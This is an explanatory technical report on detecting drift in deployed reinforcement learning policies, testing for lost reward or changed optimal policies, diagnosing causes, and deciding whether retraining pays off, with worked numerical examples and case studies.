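*Uncertainty-aware zero-touch drift management for trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G networks* (Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, 2026), from the French research institute EURECOM, describes a detector designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The detector's Composite Drift Index combines three signals, each measured against reference data from late in training, when the policy had settled. The test case is a simulated mobile network in which a policy divides radio capacity among three slices, which serve urgent messages, large numbers of sensors and ordinary mobile broadband.

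The index begins with service measures such as throughput and delay. For a list *k* of current values, the Mahalanobis distance from the reference data is

√[ (k − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (k − μ) ]

where μ holds the reference averages and Σ records how much the measures vary and how they vary together. Suppose that delay usually rises when throughput falls, with a correlation of −0.8. If throughput is one standard deviation below average and delay one above, the distance is only 1.1, because this is the usual pattern. If both are one standard deviation above average, it is 3.2. Ameur and colleagues rescale the result using a minimum and a maximum.

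The next signal is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the current and reference distributions of states and actions. If the policy is frozen, a change in this distance comes from either something outside the policy or random variation. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) notes that new states or actions are a clear sign of changed transitions only if both the policy and the environment are deterministic.

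The last signal is the policy's uncertainty. An ordinary policy network outputs a probability for each action, but a 50/50 split can mean that much experience favours neither action or that there is hardly any experience at all. An evidential network separates these cases by giving each action *i* an amount of evidence, α_i. The action's probability is its share of the total, and for *K* actions the uncertainty is

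U = K / Σ α_i

If two actions have evidence of 50 each, the split is 50/50 and the uncertainty is 0.02. With evidence of 2 each, the split is still 50/50, but the uncertainty is 0.5. The index measures how far the average uncertainty over recently visited states has moved from its reference level, in either direction.

The index is the average of the three signals, but uncertainty counts only at certain moments. It enters at regular intervals, or whenever one of the other signals exceeds its own adaptive threshold:

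threshold = recent mean + k × recent standard deviation

where *k* sets the sensitivity. At other times its contribution is zero. If the signals stand at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, the index is 0.5 with uncertainty and 0.3 without. A change that shows only in the uncertainty therefore has to wait for the next scheduled check. The adaptive thresholds do not raise the alarm themselves. That happens when the whole index passes a separate limit, which the plots set at the 95th percentile. A simple rule-based policy then takes over while the learned one retrains.

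Averaging lets several moderate signals add up to an alarm, but it can miss a strong signal when the others are weak. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) uses a stricter rule that raises an alarm only when three different detectors agree. This reduces false alarms but adds some delay.

### What the index achieved

Ameur and colleagues compared the index with three existing approaches, which they adapted to mobile networks.

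| Detector | Accuracy | Share of alarms that were right | Share of drift detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Drift Index | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Out-of-distribution detection | 0.812 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Environment monitoring | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.632 |
| Reward monitoring | 0.698 | 0.568 | 0.868 |

The index is clearly more accurate than the three rivals in this test, by 9.4, 18.4 and 20.8 percentage points, or 11.6%, 25.5% and 29.8% in relative terms. The paper's headline accuracy gain of "up to 23.4%" does not follow from these figures, because none of them is 23.4% and an "up to" claim should give the largest.

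The test conditions were favourable because the researchers simulated a sudden, lasting change, the easiest kind to notice. The index rose sharply soon afterwards for policies trained with each of the algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C. This is good evidence that the signals respond to an abrupt change in a simulated network, but the test did not show how the index would respond to a gradual change, such as a neighbourhood filling up over a year.

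A detector can also have high accuracy even when its alarm is late. If each step in a run of 10,000 is scored separately, a detector that reacts 500 steps late and is otherwise perfect gets 95%. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a fuller scoring method that counts the first alarm within a set time after the change as true, further alarms in that time as repeats, and all others as false.

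### Uncertainty as a warning signal

Uncertainty can be measured without rewards, so it could give warning before enough bad results have accumulated. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) found that evidential networks became more uncertain on driving images unlike those in their training data. However, Shen and Wornell (2024) show in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that this uncertainty need not vanish with unlimited data, whereas uncertainty from a lack of knowledge would. They regard the networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) also concludes that the values have no quantitative meaning, but that comparing them may be enough to spot unfamiliar data. An operator can therefore watch for a rise above the usual level, but should not read a value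 of 0.5 as a 50% chance of error.

In the EURECOM experiments, the slicing policy chooses continuous amounts of capacity, so the network uses a different distribution, whose parameters include α, β and ν. Ameur and colleagues take β/(α − 1) as the uncertainty. This is the expected variance of individual outcomes, which can rise even in familiar states if results become noisier. Dividing it by ν would give the uncertainty about the average outcome, which is closer to what they want to measure.

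Uncertainty also rises when users are unfamiliar, not when the mix of familiar users changes. In the three-area city, the policy trained on many users from every area. When the stadium district's share doubles, each state may look as familiar as before, and the uncertainty may hardly change, even if the policy has always served that district badly.

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, a standard test problem with no users. They scored each detector by how often it rated a disturbed moment as more abnormal than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. Disagreement among several models, a measure of uncertainty, averaged 0.720 over nine kinds of disturbance, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649. The best detector, at 0.874, predicted each next state from the current state and action and measured the error.

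A detector can rank well and still raise its alarm late. On gradual drift, the best detector scored 0.869 but took an average of 326 of the episode's remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest value it had produced on normal data held back for calibration. A detector based on rolling summaries of recent data scored only 0.799 but took 81 steps. The operator's choice of threshold may therefore matter as much as the choice of signal.

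### Refreshing the reference data

Whenever the Composite Drift Index raises no alarm, it updates its reference data with current data. This prevents repeated alarms over harmless changes, such as a new phone model that reports signal strength differently, but it can also hide a slow shift in the data.

Suppose the three-area city takes 20 weeks to move from 50/30/20% to 30/30/40%, with one percentage point of users moving each week. If each week's data replace the reference, the PSI never exceeds 0.0007 and the Jensen–Shannon distance stays below 0.01. Measured against the original data, they end at 0.24 and 0.17. Blending in new data slowly can still miss the change. If the reference moves a tenth of the way towards current users each week, the PSI after 20 weeks is only about 0.04, well under the usual limit of 0.1. Adaptive thresholds can add to the problem, since a slow rise in a signal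 also raises the recent mean used to calculate the threshold. Ameur and colleagues tested only a sudden change, so their results cannot show how serious this is in practice.

A moving reference window shows whether users have changed since last month, while a fixed reference shows whether they have changed since training. *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (2022) describes both as common designs, and Pullu and colleagues used a fixed reference for their Trendyol test. A frozen policy still reflects its training data even as its users gradually change, so its operator needs the fixed reference. Adding a moving window helps date sudden changes. The fixed reference should be replaced only when the policy is retrained or when fresh tests confirm that the policy still suits current users.

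## Test for lost reward and for a change in the best policy

An operator who measures a difference between old and new users still needs to test whether the policy now earns less reward and whether another policy would earn more. The first test needs only the rewards in the log, but the second is harder because it also requires an estimate of what other actions would have earned.

### How many users a reward test needs

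The simplest test compares the average reward in a reference window with the average in a current window. If σ is the standard deviation of reward between users and δ is the smallest fall worth detecting, the number of users needed in each window is

n = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a fall of size δ, at 80%. For a fall of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives about 1,570 users in each window. Detecting a fall half as large requires four times as many users.

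The required sample size is a number of independent users, not decisions, because someone who ignored the last prompt will probably ignore the next one too. If 157 users make ten decisions each, and the rewards of any two decisions by the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,570 decisions provide only as much information as 1,570 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 420, independent ones. It is safest to average each user's rewards first and then compare users.

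Comparing each person with their own past can also reduce the number of users needed. If the same people appear in both windows and their average rewards have a correlation of 0.6 between windows, the requirement falls from 1,570 users to about 630. But this comparison leaves out newcomers and everyone who has quit.

Delayed rewards can make performance appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose the reward is 1 if a user returns within seven days, and 70% of users do so, spread evenly over the week. Among users the app saw yesterday, only about 10% have returned so far. An operator who counts the rest as failures will see a sharp drop every day. The operator can avoid this error by including only decisions that are at least seven days old, but will then detect any real fall a week later.

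### The cost of checking repeatedly

The 5% significance level applies to a single test. An operator who runs 14 independent tests on a stable service has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm, and after 30 tests the chance is 79%. The chance grows more slowly when the tests use overlapping windows, because those tests are not independent. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls it a "fundamental trap" that any test designed for a fixed sample will raise a false alarm if it is repeated for long enough.

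One remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. For weekly tests over a year, each test would use a significance level of about 0.1%, and the number of users needed in each window would rise from 1,570 to about 3,430. This is more users than necessary, because successive tests share much of their data and the correction doesn't account for the overlap.

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both correlation and repeated checks. Their method monitors a frozen policy whose work divides into episodes of equal length. It needs a record of rewards from many past episodes, which gives the average reward μ at each step and a covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how much the reward varies at each step and how the steps vary together. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards *X*:

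s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

Here 1 is a list of ones. If the steps are independent, each reward's weight is one divided by its variance, so noisy steps get little weight. Suppose an episode has two independent steps, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the reward falls by 1 at both. The plain sum falls by 2, or 0.2 of its standard deviation. The weighted sum falls by a full standard deviation, so the weighted test needs about 1/25 as many episodes to detect the change. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test is more powerful than the weighted sum when the fall is the same at every step and the rewards follow a normal distribution. With enough episodes, the weighted sum is at least as powerful as the plain sum even if the rewards aren't normally distributed.

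To set the alarm threshold, they draw whole episodes at random from the past record and string them together into an artificial history in which nothing changes. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within each one. They run the entire monitoring procedure on this history, including all its repeated checks, and record the smallest p-value. After repeating this many times, they choose the threshold at which only 5% of the artificial histories would trigger an alarm. This 5% false-alarm rate applies to a fixed stretch of monitoring, which was 30 or 50 episodes in their experiments.

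The experiments used three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, and did not involve users. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5%. When Greenberg and Mannor increased the penalty for the controller's movements, their tests detected the drop in reward in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain average reward failed to detect it in the pendulum task even when the penalty had tripled.

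The weighted test can mislead when the reward rises at some steps and falls at others. With a shorter pendulum, it raised an alarm although the total reward had risen, because the reward fell at a few steps with large weights. With a longer pendulum, it performed badly because the reward rose slightly at those steps while falling at others. Greenberg and Mannor therefore recommend running it in parallel with standard tests, and this combination handled every change they tried. For an app, an episode could be one user's week. But the method assumes that episodes are independent, and successive weeks of the same person are not, so the operator would do better to sample whole users rather than separate weeks.

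### A test that allows constant checking

A service with no planned end date needs a test whose limit on false alarms holds indefinitely. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) provides one. The test monitors a loss between 0 and 1, such as one minus the reward, and includes a tolerance for drops in reward too small to matter.

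Suppose the average loss in the reference window was 0.30. The true average could have been higher because of sampling error, so the test uses an upper limit, say 0.33. Adding a tolerance of 0.05 gives an alarm threshold of 0.38. As new results arrive, the test calculates a lower limit for the current average loss and raises an alarm when that limit passes 0.38. The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. An ordinary confidence interval gives that assurance only for a sample size fixed in advance. If the loss stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every user or results arrive late or in batches.

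Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on image classifiers, not on policies. Among the distortions applied to pictures of handwritten digits, only shifting the digit sideways or up and down consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points. This distortion was arguably the mildest to the human eye. A test for any difference in the pictures could also have raised an alarm for the harmless distortions.

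The guarantee requires independent observations, so each user should again count once. When users change over time, the test tracks the average loss since monitoring began, which makes it slow to react after a long period of low loss. If 10,000 users had a loss of 0.30 and later ones have 0.45, the running average doesn't reach 0.38 until more than 11,400 of the later users have arrived. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that this can be avoided by starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does, but the guarantee is then weaker. With an error level of δ for each test, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations, so a level of 5% guarantees an average wait of only 20 observations. To guarantee 10,000, the level would have to be 0.01%.

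### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods add information about what has changed. *WATCH* (2025) adjusts to mild changes in a model's inputs and raises an alarm when a change is too severe to adjust to. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If the main alarm sounds while the inputs look the same, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. In a service with users, this would suggest that people are responding differently, not that the population has changed. Farran's monitor, for models that forecast probabilities, also estimates when the change happened, since the alarm can come much later. It was considerably slower to detect local drift. Both methods are for predictive models, not policies.

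*The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) monitors deployed reinforcement learning by measuring the interaction between policy and environment. In 168 trials with artificial disturbances, this measure left its normal range after a median of 42 observation windows, compared with 184 for reward. Reward was slower because the damage had to build up over whole episodes before it showed. However, the interaction can change without any loss of reward, so an operator could use such a measure as an early warning and a reward test to confirm the harm.

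*Deciding When to Decide* (2026) comes closest to testing for recoverable loss. It monitors a fixed decision and raises an alarm only when the decision is worse than the best alternative by more than a set tolerance. It checks at a fixed number of evenly spaced times and divides the allowed error among them. The paper also proves that a decision that is good enough for both the old and the new population is good enough for every mixture of the two, so a gradual changeover cannot cause an alarm by itself. In the prompting example, prompting everyone was the best policy when 80% of users were responsive and when 50% were, so it was also the best at every share in between. But a deployed policy makes different decisions in different states, and its actions affect later states, so testing for a change in the best policy requires the Q-function.

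### Testing the Q-function

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Li and colleagues, presents a test to detect a date at which the optimal Q-function changed. The test uses logged states, actions and rewards from a group of users over the same period.

The test splits the log at each candidate date *u* and estimates *Q** separately from the data before and after. It uses fitted Q-iteration, which starts with all values at zero. For each logged decision, the method adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It then fits a regression to all the decisions that predicts this total from the state and action. The fitted values replace the old ones, and the process repeats until they settle. The test skips dates close to either end of the log, where one side would have too little data.

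It then compares the two estimates for every state and action. A large difference may only reflect a state that few users visited, so the test divides each difference by its standard error, σ̂. For example, the estimated value of prompting a user who has just opened the app might fall by 0.9 with a standard error of 0.3, and that of prompting a user late at night by 1.2 with a standard error of 0.8. The fall of 0.9 is stronger evidence, at 3 standard errors compared with 1.5. For a log that runs from *T*₀ to *T*, the test statistic is the largest value, over all dates, states and actions, of

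√[(u − T₀)(T − u)] / (T − T₀) × |Q̂_before(s, a) − Q̂_after(s, a)| / σ̂(s, a)

The factor at the front is 0.5 for a date in the middle of the log and 0.3 for a date a tenth of the way in, so it gives less weight to uneven splits. Li and colleagues also provide a version that averages the differences over the states and actions in the log instead of taking the largest one.

The largest of many noisy differences tends to be high even when nothing has changed, so the test uses a multiplier bootstrap to set a threshold that allows for this. Each logged decision has an error, which is the gap between the value the fitted Q-function predicts and the observed reward plus the discounted next value. The bootstrap multiplies every error by a new random number with mean zero and calculates how much the two Q-estimates would differ because of this noise alone. Repeating this many times shows how large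 the statistic gets by chance. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the simulated statistic exceeds the real one. The calculation is manageable because the Q-function doesn't need refitting each time.

To find the most recent change point, the operator applies the test to a short stretch at the end of the log, then to longer and longer stretches until one shows a change. The estimated change point is the starting date of the last stretch that showed no change. The operator can train a new policy on the data after that date.

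In simulations with 25 users, 100 time points and a change halfway through, the test kept false alarms near the intended rate and usually dated sudden changes correctly. Its dates for gradual changes were more scattered. In another simulation, with 100 users and a change at week 25 of 50, Li and colleagues found that the estimated dates clustered around week 30. The users' states took about five weeks to settle after the change, and testing a period that included those weeks could still produce a false alarm.

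### What the Q-function test ignores

A change in only the mix of states should not trigger the Q-function test, because *Q** does not depend on how often each state occurs. For example, if the prompting app can detect which users are tired, a fall in the share of responsive users can trigger a reward test but should not trigger the Q-function test, because the value of a prompt for each kind of user has not changed.

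An alarm does not prove that the best action has changed. Li and colleagues show that a constant *Q** implies a constant best policy, but the best policy can also stay the same when *Q** changes. If every reward falls by 0.1 and γ is 0.9, all the Q-values fall by 1 and their order stays the same. The test can detect this loss, but retraining cannot recover any of it. The same happens if the app cannot tell who is tired and the responsive share falls from 80% to 50%. The apparent value of prompting falls, but prompting is still the better choice.

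Li and colleagues considered testing the best policy directly, but a tiny change in the estimated values can switch the best action, which makes the sampling error very hard to calculate. Their theory also assumes a clear gap between the best action and the next best. That assumption fails near a switching point, such as the 37.5% in the prompting example.

In practice, the test is best suited to services that randomise some of their actions, because a frozen policy that always prompts users produces no data on what happens without a prompt.

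Other tests look for changes in the rewards and transitions themselves. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports accurate change-point detection with both approaches. *DARLING* (2026) runs a separate reward detector for each combination of state, action and step in an episode, and a transition detector for each possible next state from each combination. With ten states, two actions and five steps, that makes 100 reward detectors and 1,000 transition detectors. It also tries actions at regular intervals so that every detector receives data, and restarts learning after an alarm. This can locate a change precisely, but the operator of a frozen policy would have to allow deliberate exploration.

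### The Intern Health Study

Li and colleagues applied their test to data from the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed doctors in the first year of their training in the United States. At the start of each of 26 weeks, an app sent each intern a suggestion to be more active with probability 1/4. Fitbit devices recorded steps and sleep, and interns reported their mood every day. The state contained the previous week's steps, sleep and mood, and the steps from the week before that. The reward was the week's average step count.

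The researchers suspected that interns might tire of the messages. They analysed three medical specialties separately, because work schedules differ and a change might come at a different time in each. They used the first 22 weeks to look for a change and train new policies, and the last four to evaluate them. The table compares a policy trained only on data after the detected change with one trained on all 22 weeks, and with the study's own random messages. The figures are estimated differences in steps a day, and the ranges cover discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95.

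| Specialty | Interns | Latest change found | Compared with training on all 22 weeks | Compared with random messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | Around week 16 | +129 to +168 | +413 to +519 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | Around week 17 | −112 to −42 | +127 to +152 |
| Family practice | 125 | None | 0 | +26 to +95 |

In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues reported an average benefit of 100 additional steps a day in some specialties. In the detailed results, finding the change point improved on using all the data only in emergency medicine, by about 2%. In paediatrics it made the policy worse. The evidence there suggested at least two changes, with interns in the final weeks responding much as they had early in the study. Discarding the early weeks therefore removed useful data and left only about five weeks to learn from.

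All these gains are estimates from past data, because no intern received messages from the new policies. The researchers used fitted Q-evaluation, a form of off-policy evaluation that resembles fitted Q-iteration but estimates the value of the actions a given policy would choose instead of the best ones. They also assumed that nothing changed during the last four weeks, and they reported no margins of error. The test does not identify the cause of the change. The interns may have tired of the messages, but a new hospital rotation or colder weather could also change how they respond.

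### When only some users change

Splitting interns by specialty worked because the researchers had a plausible grouping in advance. Often nobody knows which users have changed, and testing everyone together makes a change in one group harder to detect. Suppose the value of a prompt falls by 1.0 for a fifth of users and stays the same for the rest. The average falls by only 0.2. A test on the affected fifth alone would be as sensitive as a test on everyone with five times the original total number of users. If the value rises for some users and falls for others, the changes can cancel out in the average.

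*Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that searches for the groups and the change points together. It starts with a rough guess of the latest change point, groups users whose states have followed similar transitions since that date, then looks for the latest change point within each group. It repeats these two steps several times, using the new dates to regroup the users. It tries different starting dates and numbers of groups, and selects the result that fits the data best after a penalty for each extra group. The main version tests for changes in the transitions, but the algorithm can use the Q-function test instead.

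Pooling the records of similar users makes smaller changes detectable. In theory, 100 pooled records can reveal a change about a tenth as large as a single record can, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, sorting users into groups is harder than finding when a change happened, and it requires a long record for each user. If the records are short, adding more users does not remove the sorting errors, so the method is poorly suited to a sudden influx of new users.

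Hu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated groups of 25 users. In one group, the effect of an action on the next state switched from negative to positive at time 35, and in the other it switched from positive to negative at time 15. The average effect over all 50 users was therefore zero before time 15 and after time 35, although the effect had reversed for every user. In a longer simulation with similar groups, policies trained on the detected groups and periods earned nearly as much reward as those trained on the true ones. Policies that ignored the groups, the change points or both earned significantly less.

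The method did less well when changes were subtle. In a simulation modelled on the Intern Health Study, with three groups of 50 users over 26 weeks, it recovered the groups and dates almost perfectly when messages had a strong effect. When the effect was weak, its score for grouping users was only slightly above 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate groups don't always need separate policies. When Hu and colleagues simulated two groups with different transitions but the same best policy, a single policy trained on everyone's data did best.

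## Find the cause and decide whether to retrain

A test can show that reward has fallen or that the Q-function has changed without showing why. The cause matters because retraining fixes only some problems. A policy retrained on faulty records may get worse, and one retrained on data from a holiday month may be out of date a few weeks later. Even after a lasting change in users, retraining is worthwhile only if the reward it recovers is worth more than retraining costs.

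### A diagnostic order

It makes sense to start with the causes that are cheapest to check and leave those that need an experiment until last.

| Order | Possible cause | What to check | What to do if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging or software fault | Missing or late data, and any new software version around the date of the change | Repair the fault and keep the bad records out of training |
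| 2 | Season | The same weeks in earlier years | Keep the policy if its training data covered the season |
| 3 | Different users | Old rewards for each type of user, reweighted to the current mix | Check how well the policy serves the types that have become common |
| 4 | Users responding differently | Current and old rewards for the same type of user | Estimate what other actions would now earn |
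| 5 | The policy's own effect | A small group that a fixed rule serves | Allow for users' reactions when choosing a new policy |

*MLOps* (2023), a guide for policymakers, also recommends checking for a broken data pipeline first, because this is usually the most likely cause of a change in performance and the easiest to prove. An analyst could easily have blamed users for the effects of two software faults in Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial. In the first, the system exceeded a limit on data requests per minute as more participants joined, so it received empty replies and could not determine a participant's current state. In the second, a program did not wait long enough for the prompt schedules and sent blank ones to some participants' apps. Anyone who looked only at the prompting records might have concluded that the algorithm had stopped selecting prompts for those participants. *Monitoring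 Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* reports that automatic checks caught the first fault and clinic staff noticed the second on a dashboard. The algorithm was also designed to store malformed data without learning from it.

Such faults can last a long time. Ghosh and colleagues warn that, without dedicated monitoring, failures in algorithms of this kind can spread rapidly and silently. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers. One described an input that had lacked half its values for a "long time". To diagnose such problems, the engineers typically split their data by customer group and looked for failures with something in common. A fall that affects only one phone model or begins on the day of a release suggests a fault, whereas one that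 affects only newcomers suggests a change in users.

### Separate the mix of users from their responses

In the prompting example, an app that prompts everyone earned 0.68 per decision when 80% of users were responsive. Suppose that half are responsive now and the app earns only 0.05. To find out how much of the fall comes from the new mix, the operator multiplies the old reward for each type of user by that type's current share:

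0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.20

The new mix of users accounts for the fall from 0.68 to 0.20, but not for the further fall of 0.15. To calculate this, the operator has to know each user's type, perhaps from a survey, even though the policy does not. If the operator does not know the types, the whole fall of 0.63 looks like a change in how users respond.

Suppose the survey shows that a prompt now earns 0.8 from responsive users and −0.7 from tired ones, which gives the observed average of 0.05. Both types are then responding less well than before. How much of the fall is due to the changed responses and how much to the changed mix of users depends on which change is calculated first. Applying the new responses to the old mix gives 0.50, so in this order responses account for 0.18 of the fall and the mix for 0.45.

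Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this choice by measuring the change in responses on a shared population. If a kind of user had share *p* before and has share *q* now, its weight in the shared population is proportional to

p q / (p + q)

The weight is large only for users who are common in both periods. In the example, the shared population is 68% responsive and 32% tired, and the fall divides into three steps:

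| Step | Reward before and after the step | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix to shared mix, with old responses | 0.68 to 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Old responses to new responses, with the shared mix | 0.49 to 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Shared mix to new mix, with new responses | 0.32 to 0.05 | 0.27 |

Real users differ in more ways than this, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old records from new ones and calculate the weights from its output. They give the most weight to records that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either period.

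They suggest a different remedy for each step. If the first is large, familiar but difficult cases have become more common, and it may be enough to retrain on old data with more weight on those cases. A large second step may call for new data or new inputs, because old records no longer show how people respond. A large third step points to users who were rare or absent in training, so the remedy is to collect data about them. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, but only 61% in Maryland.

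The method is for prediction models. It can help explain why the current policy earns less, but it does not estimate what another policy would earn. In the example, prompting everyone still earns 0.05. If sending nothing still earns 0, no policy with the same observations can do better than prompting everyone, and none of the lost 0.63 can be recovered.

### What a fixed-rule group adds

If an app prompts every user, its operator can't tell how users behave without prompts or whether the prompting has worn them out. The operator can learn both by assigning a small random group of users to a fixed rule from the first day.

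Suppose the rule prompts these users at random half the time. At first it earns 0.34 per decision, half as much as prompting everyone. The change in the mix alone would reduce this to 0.10. If the group now earns 0.025, each prompt is worth 0.05, the same as under the policy. The extra loss then probably has a cause that affects everyone, such as a phone update that hides notifications. If the group earns 0.10, a prompt is still worth 0.20 to people who receive half as many prompts, and the policy's frequent prompting is the more likely cause.

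Both groups live through the same season, so the comparison does not need data from earlier years. Each group needs about 450 prompted users to distinguish 0.05 from 0.20, according to the sample-size formula for reward tests. Users under the fixed rule originally earn 0.34 less reward per decision, so having 2% of users in that group lowers the app's average reward by 1%.

A software fault can still mislead the operator if it affects only the program that runs the policy, because the fixed-rule group will then do better for reasons unrelated to prompting. In ride-hailing or mobile networks, the two groups also compete for the same drivers or radio capacity, so the policy can change the results of the fixed-rule group.

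These checks can rule out some causes, but no general method can identify an unknown source of shift from interaction data. Wibowo and colleagues leave this as an open research problem. They knew the source in their experiments because they had made the change themselves.

### Two changes at Meta

*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that counters scraping, the automated copying of people's data from Instagram and Facebook. For each suspicious account, the system chooses from actions such as showing a warning, asking for a code sent by text message, disabling the account or doing nothing. It is a contextual bandit, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that predicts the result of each action without modelling how it leads to later states. It retrains every day and gives more weight to recent data.

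Meta randomly assigned accounts to either the learned system or hand-written rules. On Instagram, accounts under the learned system did 59% less scraping than those under the rules, measured by how much personal information each request obtained. On Facebook, where the rules were more sophisticated, the reduction was 4.5%.

On Instagram, the system could ask account owners to upload photos of their face. Engineers introduced a bug that left some people stuck at this check, unable to use their accounts. The new data showed that the check was greatly reducing legitimate use, and two days after the bug was observed, the system had stopped choosing it altogether, without an engineer having to change its settings.

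In the reward data, this fault could look the same as users starting to give up when asked for a photo. Retraining limited the harm but didn't identify the cause, and engineers still had to repair the check. A policy that never chooses an action gets no evidence that the action works again. Meta's system can find this out because it explores, but a policy that retrains only on its own fixed choices might avoid the check indefinitely.

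The other change came from the scrapers. A new warning blocked further requests until the account acknowledged it. In a two-week experiment, adding the warning cut scraping by 15%, and the system chose it 13% of the time. Meta then enlarged the experiment, and a month later the system was choosing the warning only 4% of the time. Traffic analysis showed that some abusive accounts resumed scraping almost immediately after seeing the warning, which suggests that the scrapers had learned to get around it.

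Here the policy's own action probably caused the change in behaviour. The analysis of individual accounts is stronger evidence for this than the falling selection rate, which could also have resulted from a bug in the warning or a different set of accounts in the larger experiment. If users keep reacting to each new policy, repeated retraining may never reach the best one. In this case, total scraping still fell by 24% over the month, although this before-and-after comparison had no control group.

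Neither case includes a frozen version of the system, so the results do not show how much daily retraining gained.

### When retraining pays

Once the operator has ruled out a fault or a passing season, the decision depends on three quantities. Let *G* be the recoverable loss per day, *D* the number of days for which the new policy will stay useful, and *C* the full cost of retraining in the same units as the reward. Retraining pays if

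G × D > C

When 30% of the prompting app's users were responsive, the recoverable loss was 0.12 reward units per decision, or 12,000 units a day at 100,000 contacts a day. If retraining takes resources worth 60,000 units, it breaks even in five days. A retrained policy that stays useful for 30 days produces a net gain of 300,000 units, while one that lasts three days produces a net loss of 24,000.

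The same cost gives very different answers for other mixes of users:

| Responsive users | Recoverable loss per contact | Recoverable loss per day | Days to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 37% | 0.008 | 800 | 75 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 12,000 | 5 |

The new policy's advantage may also shrink as users continue to change. If it starts at 12,000 units a day and falls by 10% each day, retraining breaks even on the seventh day instead of the fifth. If it falls by 25% each day, the total gain never exceeds 48,000 units, so retraining never breaks even.

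Retraining requires computing, data cleaning, staff time and testing, and the new policy may turn out worse. There may also be a period of poor service during the change. *RANPilot* (2026) measured this period for two AI models after a major reconfiguration of a radio network. With continued learning, the models took 29 and 20 minutes to reach 95% of their best performance. Collecting new data and training from scratch took only slightly longer, at 31 and 21 minutes.

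The recoverable loss is an upper limit on what retraining can gain, because the new policy is unlikely to be the best possible one. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports that, in practitioners' experience, retraining does not always restore performance. After a sudden change such as the COVID-19 pandemic, there may be too little new data, and the model's inputs may no longer help predict anything.

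A safer calculation uses the estimated gain of an actual candidate policy, with its margin of error. If off-policy evaluation puts the gain between 0.02 and 0.22 per contact, recovering the cost could take anywhere from 3 to 30 days. The operator must then weigh the value of a better estimate against the reward lost while waiting for it.

### Forecast future performance

The payback rule considers one retraining at a time. An operator who retrains today may have to do so again next month, and might do better to wait until a change is complete. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the problem as choosing a whole series of retraining dates. They divide time into periods and seek the dates that minimise

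α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong.

Suppose the current model's forecast error rates for the next three periods are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36, while a new model's are 0.25, 0.27 and 0.29. The total is 0.99 for keeping the current model and 0.81 plus α for retraining, so retraining is better if α is 0.1 but worse if α is 0.3.

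Their method, UPF, makes these forecasts from a record of how well each past model performed on later data. It fits a simple regression that predicts a model's error rate from its training date, the date of use, the gap between them and a summary of how far the data have shifted. The regression can also forecast how models that have not been trained yet will perform. Because the forecasts are uncertain, UPF compares pessimistic estimates, and retrains if the 95th percentile of total future cost is lower with retraining than without.

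Regol and colleagues tested the method on seven classification datasets, five of them real. The next table shows results for one of these, where the task was to predict whether Australian electricity prices would rise or fall. ADWIN is a drift alarm that triggers retraining when it detects a change in the data. The fixed schedule retrains at the frequency that looked best on past data. Lower total costs are better.

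| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Fixed schedule | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
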